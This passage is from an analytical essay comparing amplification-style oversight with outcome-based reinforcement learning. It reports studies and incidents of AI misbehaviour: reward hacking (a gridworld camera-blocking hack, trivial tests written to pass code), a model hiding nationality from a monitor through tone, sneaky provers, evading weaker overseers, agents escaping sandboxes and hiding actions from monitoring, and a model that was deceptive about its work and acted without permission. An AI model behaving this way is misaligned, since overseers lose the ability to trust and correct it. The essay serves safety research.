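On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. Crafting doesn't divide this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and crafts the wall. Teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already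 see, and used up their budget on messages about this work.

Kim and colleagues call the loss of shared context a "coordination tax". Their teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent. The number of turns rose faster than the number of agents, and their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7 for one agent. With a fixed budget, little is left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Performance rises and then falls as agents join, while token use grows with the square of their number. On logic problems, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters became 27% less accurate as the team grew from one agent to eight.

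Some of the best-known numbers from Kim and colleagues overstate the danger of using teams of agents. They estimated, from the text agents produced while working, that teams without communication amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. But the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

Their most relevant result for the trend is that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. A better model passes that threshold on more tasks, so on any fixed test the value of splitting the work should fade as models improve, as the bitter lesson predicts. But developers would then move on to harder tasks, where the model would start below the threshold again. The result is therefore consistent with the benefit either disappearing or shifting to new work.

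The 45% threshold is also less certain than it looks. It held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, but Kim and colleagues tried only 20 tasks in each. In their statistical model, the link between strong single agents and poor returns from extra agents was no longer significant once they accounted for having only six sets of tasks, and they describe it as a direction, not a confirmed effect. In the office tasks, a single agent was already right 63% of the time, yet debating teams still did slightly better.

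These teams resemble the composite in amplification, but there is no distillation step. Folding a team's work into one model can save most of the overhead. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced teams with one agent that had a library of skills, and came close to their performance with far fewer tokens. This stopped working once the library grew past a certain size, mainly because similar skills became easy to confuse, though arranging the skills in a hierarchy helped. The agent reads its skills as instructions and doesn't train on them, so the experiment is only a loose analogy for distillation.

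### The price of answers that people can check

Human structure can also reduce a model's performance by making its work readable. The standard measurement comes from Kirchner, Chen and colleagues' *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), which tested models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. They first trained a model only on whether its answers were correct, and it became accurate, but its solutions grew long and strange. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

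Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct.
2. The prover plays one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do.
3. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick no longer works.

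The helpful solutions stayed as easy for people to check as the untrained model's, but the prover gained only half as much accuracy as it did from training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) read Kirchner and colleagues' figures as showing that the readable model got about 60% of the problems right and the model trained on correctness alone about 80%.

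Kirchner and colleagues warned that they might have overstated the loss of accuracy, because they required the model's working both to find the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee instead trained one model, the solver, only to be correct, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier could check, with the same final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a version of the older method reached 22.3%.

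So the legibility tax may come from poor training design rather than from readability itself. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't ask people to check the results. They also note that their version of the older method gave the prover no room to think before writing its proof, which may have held it back. The translated solution also has a drawback for process-based supervision, because it argues for the answer and needn't show how the solver found it.

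Neither experiment measured how the tax changes as provers get larger. The nearest evidence is about the compute gap between prover and verifier. Training worked when the verifier had between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the prover's compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the prover was weak and hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that some verifiers are too weak, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. If an overseer's compute stayed fixed while the models' compute grew fivefold a year, the gap would widen from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold in 17 months.

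### Overseers that are weaker than the model

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies that gap directly by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and gives each player an Elo rating, as in chess. A player's rating at overseeing or evading oversight rises with its general ability, except when the player is too weak to do the task at all or already as good as the task allows.

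The proposal under study is nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Iterated amplification climbs in a similar way, since each version of X helps to train a better one. More steps make each gap smaller but add places where the process can fail, and the analysis finds the number of steps that gives the best chance overall. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player would normally win ten times as often as the weaker, the chances of success were as follows:

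| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fell further when the systems under oversight were stronger, which is a problem for any method that relies on a chain of overseers. The debate result also shows that the form of oversight matters a great deal. But the results cover only four games, and they don't show how much computation it would take to raise the chance of success to an acceptable level. None of the games tests whether a person can split a question well.

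### Returns on the rival method

The penalty is a ratio, so it also depends on how well outcome-based training turns computation into performance. An independent estimate from October 2025, based on OpenAI's published charts of its reasoning models' scores on the AIME mathematics contest, suggested that reinforcement learning does this poorly. Giving o1 about 100 times more computation to think with raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. From early o1 to o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore added around 15 points, half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking time.

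Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because it made up a small share of the total training cost. If it costs 1% as much as a model's initial training, using ten times more adds about 9% to the total. Once the two cost the same, using ten times more multiplies the total by 5.5. A July 2025 chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point. By this estimate, little room remained to scale reinforcement learning cheaply.

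There are several objections to this conclusion. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and xAI's chart had no numbers either. The slopes come mainly from one mathematics contest. Companies keep their training methods secret and have a strong incentive to find more efficient ones. A reader of the estimate pointed to academic work in which a better training recipe made the returns more predictable, and to other work in which data quality mattered more than compute. Models have also kept improving since then. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Public results don't show how much of this improvement came from more reinforcement learning, so they don't refute the estimated slope, but they are evidence against the idea that progress was about to stall.

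If the slope of 15 points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is roughly right, a compute penalty of 2 would lower the developer's score on such a test by only four or five points. But if human splitting lowered the score by 15 points at equal compute, the developer would need ten times as much reinforcement learning to recover them. The better returns on thinking time are more hopeful for amplification, because distillation might turn them into a better model. However, a rival can do the same with a model's own long reasoning, without needing a human to split the questions.

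### The experiment that would measure it

The public record contains no measurement of k for amplification itself across scales. A direct measurement would extend the fair test of step 4, in which copies of one model train on the same task by different methods:

1. Choose tasks with a hidden answer key, some that divide into parallel parts, as financial analysis does, and some that don't, like crafting.
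2. Train models at four budgets of compute, each ten times the last. At each budget train one copy on outcomes, one by amplification with human splits, and one by amplification with splits that the model has learned.
3. Count all the computation, including what goes into producing training answers, training H' and checking the results.
4. Draw each method's performance against its compute. The horizontal distance between two curves is k, and the change in that distance from small budgets to large ones shows whether k grows.

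The experiment has to cover a wide range of compute. If k = S^0.1, the penalty rises by only 26% for each tenfold increase, which noise in training could easily hide, but it doubles over a thousandfold range. The copy with learned splits separates the effect of the supervision method from the effect of human splits. If both amplified copies fall behind equally, the supervision method is the problem. If only the copy with human splits falls behind, Sutton's explanation fits better.

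Percentages are a poor scale for such curves, because the step from 89% to 99% is usually much harder than the step from 50% to 60%, and scores stop rising once the tasks are too easy. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings instead. Suppose one system makes ten times as many independent attempts as another of equal skill, and each submits its best. The best attempt overall is ten times as likely to come from the larger set, and odds of ten to one correspond to a gap of exactly 400 Elo points. A system that trails by 120 points at equal compute is therefore about as far behind as an equally skilled system that made half as many attempts. This expresses a gap in quality as compute spent on answering, but expressing it as training compute would still require the measured curves.

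Amplification is also least necessary on tasks with an answer key, so researchers could repeat the experiment with the test Bowkis and colleagues proposed, in which laypeople supervise specialist work. The rival method would then have to train on laypeople's ratings of whole answers. Amplification could do better on this test, with a k below 1, at the same scale where it does worse on mathematics.

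## Can outcome training and decomposed oversight be combined?

Step 5 of the argument claims that developers have to choose between amplification and end-to-end training, and that they won't accept a large penalty for the safer method. Several proposals would avoid that choice by training a model partly on results and partly on the judgment of a person with AI helpers. They differ in how much supervision they trade for capability. OpenAI's pauses in training during 2026 offer some evidence on the second claim.

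### Three mixtures from 2020

Hubinger analysed three ways of loosening imitative amplification. In each, the combination of a person H and the model M, which he writes Amp(M), still supervises training. His paper contains no experiments, so his judgments about competitiveness are reasoned guesses.

Approval-based amplification replaces imitation with ratings. M proposes an answer, the composite rates it, and M trains to earn high ratings. Because people usually find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one, Hubinger thinks M may learn more efficiently from ratings than from a measure of how closely it copied the composite. He isn't sure, since a strong language model could make that measure quite informative too.

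But the method then no longer approaches HCH, the tree made up only of people. Instead, it approaches a tree in which people alternate with models, each trained to please a person who relies on an earlier model. Such a tree could contain ideas that no person would have had, but also ideas that merely sound good. If those fail quickly when someone tries them, the developer will notice, but if they take years to fail, as a transit plan would, the method will look more competitive than it is. The developer could get HCH back by having people rate each answer by how close it is to what they would have done before seeing it, but that would also discard the new ideas.

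Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement-learning objective keeps the imitation and adds a reward for results:

1. H works on a task with a measurable result, such as a game, and asks M for help.
2. M's answers count as its actions, and they earn more reward the better H does.
3. M also trains, as before, to imitate the composite's answers.

The developer can change the weight on each part during training. M approaches HCH if the weight on reward shrinks to zero, and adopts whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the environment if the weight on imitation shrinks to zero. Hubinger also considers a constraint, under which M is trained to maximise reward but must stay within a fixed distance of HCH.

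Reward could greatly speed up training, especially on long tasks where it is hard to tell which action led to success. Imitation also helps M learn from reward, because it gives M something to learn from when reward is rare. But if the developer phases out the reward, M should keep only what HCH could have done anyway. Phasing out the reward therefore helps with the cost version of the bitter-lesson argument but not the ceiling version. Constraining M to stay close to HCH might let M become somewhat more capable than HCH, and how safe that is depends on how the developer measures the distance between them.

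The reward also encourages both honesty and deception in M. M gets more reward if it explains things in a way H can use, which should make it easier to oversee. It also gets more reward for changing H's behaviour, and tricking H is one way to do that.

Amplification alongside reinforcement learning uses separate models for outcome training and amplification. The developer trains an agent on results, with a penalty whenever the composite judges that the agent is likely to be deceptive or dangerous. At the same time, the developer trains M to imitate the composite and to tell H whatever H needs to predict the agent's actions and their effects. The developer then discards the agent and releases only M.

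The agent trains with few restrictions, which Hubinger thinks could make this approach much more competitive than other forms of amplification. But the developer has to train two models, and the method fails if M can't learn to explain the agent. For example, if the agent finds a transit layout that works for reasons no tree of people can follow, M can't pass those reasons on, and they are lost when the agent is discarded. Hubinger also warns that a capable agent could do harm before then, by steering M's training or by breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it trains.

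### MONA: approval in place of long-run reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with its immediate reward and with the rewards that follow. MONA cuts off the later rewards and puts an overseer's forecast in their place:

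- ordinary training: reward for this step + expected reward from all later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer approves an action if it looks useful for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. The agent can still follow long plans, but training encourages only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through several steps that would not earn it separately. In the simplest of the three experiments, an agent on a grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 for every step, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera can score with both boxes. A 10-step honest route would earn about 0.90, while a 30-step hack would earn about 1.70. Ordinary training credits the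 early push that blocked the camera with this later gain. Under MONA, the same push earns only −0.01 plus the overseer's approval, and the overseer has no reason to want the push.

The fully short-sighted agent didn't learn the hack, while agents that optimised over long horizons did. Farquhar and colleagues also added random noise to the overseer's approval. When the approval was poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they found a horizon at which it succeeded without the hack.

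The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards at each step, and differed only in that ordinary training also used the second step's reward to train the first step.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests from a description of a problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor code that passed them. This model earned a higher reward than the MONA model but did worse on a hidden set of good tests.

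In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion. It scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and the swap made little difference to it.

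In MONA, the approval for a step has to be a forecast, made without seeing the step's outcome. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen model finish each task and used the result as the approval for the first step. The hidden code came back because the frozen model also responded to the tone of the summary. Judging the step by its outcome had reintroduced the incentive that MONA removes.

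### What MONA gives up

MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training in both language-model tasks, but its real performance in the programming task was better. The comparison favours MONA because the researchers chose tasks where cheating raised the measured reward. Where the reward is accurate, MONA loses good strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be unlikely to have produced a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players until the game was over. Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement for the same reason, and the MONA researchers accept this as a limitation of their method.

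A developer can adjust this tradeoff by counting the real rewards for the next few steps and using approval only for the steps after that. Counting real rewards over more steps generally makes the agent stronger but also gives it more opportunities to cheat.

The overseer can use decomposition to decide which steps to approve. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to use slow, expensive methods such as entire research projects, and a person working with copies of the model could also serve as the overseer. How that person divided the task would then affect which steps looked sensible, but the model could still carry out each step in its own way. However, a stronger overseer can create new problems. If a prediction market supplied the approval in the loan task, traders might spot the hidden code, correctly predict a high reward, and so approve the cheating.

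MONA also does nothing about hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also doesn't stop the agent from gaining by misleading the overseer about the current step. Each step therefore has to be short enough that the overseer can judge it well and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in it. Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody knows how short that is for very capable systems.

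In January 2025 the researchers who introduced MONA advised against using it to train the systems of the time, because the stakes were low and they thought developers could still notice and patch reward hacks. Their one exception was a developer who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

### Outcomes where someone can check them

A simpler compromise is to choose the training method by task, as Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb suggests. Developers would train on results where a program or a reliable judge can check them, and use decomposed judgment for the rest.

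Outcome training and decomposed oversight can each handle part of the same task. To compare two transit designs, a developer could train one model to forecast passenger numbers and maintenance costs, and correct it as real figures came in. A person helped by other models would decide which forecasts to ask for and how much weight to give each. The person could still overlook an important question, so this arrangement limits the damage from a poor human decomposition but doesn't eliminate it.

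Keeping the two kinds of training apart is harder when one model does both jobs, because habits it learns on checkable tasks may spread. Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, was pessimistic about this in lectures published online as Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He argued that current training produces models that aim for high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He didn't think developers could yet rely on any available fix.

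A penalty might fail even when the judge catches most cheats. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 attempts at a hard problem included one correct program and 20 cheats. If the judge catches 19 of the cheats, one cheat and one correct program remain, so half of the rewards still go to cheating.

### Oversight inside current training

OpenAI has described the combination of outcome training and decomposed oversight that it now uses or recommends. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

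According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines suggest that AI agents and people both check the training data, and that developers tune automated graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. They also suggest that a live AI monitor look for misaligned actions and be able to pause a run automatically.

The guidelines keep reinforcement learning as the training method and add supervision around it. This differs from amplification, which splits a task into subquestions and trains the model on answers assembled from them. The bitter lesson is a weak argument against such oversight, which restricts what the model may do far more than how it solves a problem.

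OpenAI's guideline that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning closely fits MONA's results. METR had already credited OpenAI with this practice. Farquhar and colleagues had drawn a similar lesson from the loan task, that developers who train a model over a whole task against a monitor should expect it to hide its reasoning. OpenAI therefore uses the reasoning to detect misbehaviour but not to set the reward. This protects the monitor, but it also means that OpenAI never uses the most informative evidence about how a model works directly to improve the model.

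### Would developers pay?

In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited that incident and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* noted that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

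OpenAI slowed down under commercial pressure. Liu Xiaojie's (2026) article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI pauses frontier model training for two weeks"), cited reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Revenue had risen 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while the operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic was growing much faster.

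OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. More repairs may be needed, since the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

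The previous section's conversion between delay and compute shows how large these costs were. It assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Cost | Delay | Equivalent compute penalty k |
|---|---|---|
| September pause | 11 days | 1.05 |
| August pause | 14 days | 1.06 |
| Monitoring, if it applied to all training compute | about 6 weeks | 1.2 |
| Amplification in the 2018 toy tasks | about 5 months | 2 |

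The monitoring row comes from an OpenAI estimate that Liu reported. OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools, and this takes about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. The figure for training as a whole is lower, because not all training is of that kind. The pauses also stopped only part of the company's work.

So OpenAI accepted losses equivalent to a few per cent of compute for each pause, and a lasting loss of at most about a fifth. That is evidence against the strongest form of step 5, on which a developer would refuse any penalty. It is much weaker evidence about a penalty of 2, and almost no evidence about a penalty of 10. Pauses could still add up. If a company lost 25 days every quarter, it would fall a further 100 days behind a rival that didn't pause each year, and a growing gap is harder to accept than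 a fixed one.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is weaker evidence than it may look, because OpenAI gave up one release but kept the training method. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since customers don't want such a product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and the company hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and build later models from it.

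The safety cases may be the more lasting burden. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported in September that OpenAI was preparing them before reinforcement-learning runs it expected to add a lot of capability. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and would be "well worth this cost". In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". But those requirements had been in force for only a few months, and OpenAI had adopted them after a public failure. Outsiders also find it hard to tell a safety delay from a disappointing training run, as some readers quoted by Liu complained.

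All of this comes from one company. Thezvi argued that Anthropic could hold back its next large models because it was ahead at the time. This applies Hubinger's condition for training competitiveness to a pause. A company that is behind has less room to pause. If every leading developer accepted the same 20% overhead for monitoring, none would lose ground to the others, and thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a joint safety-standards body by early 2027. Altman also supported federal safety requirements, but President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".
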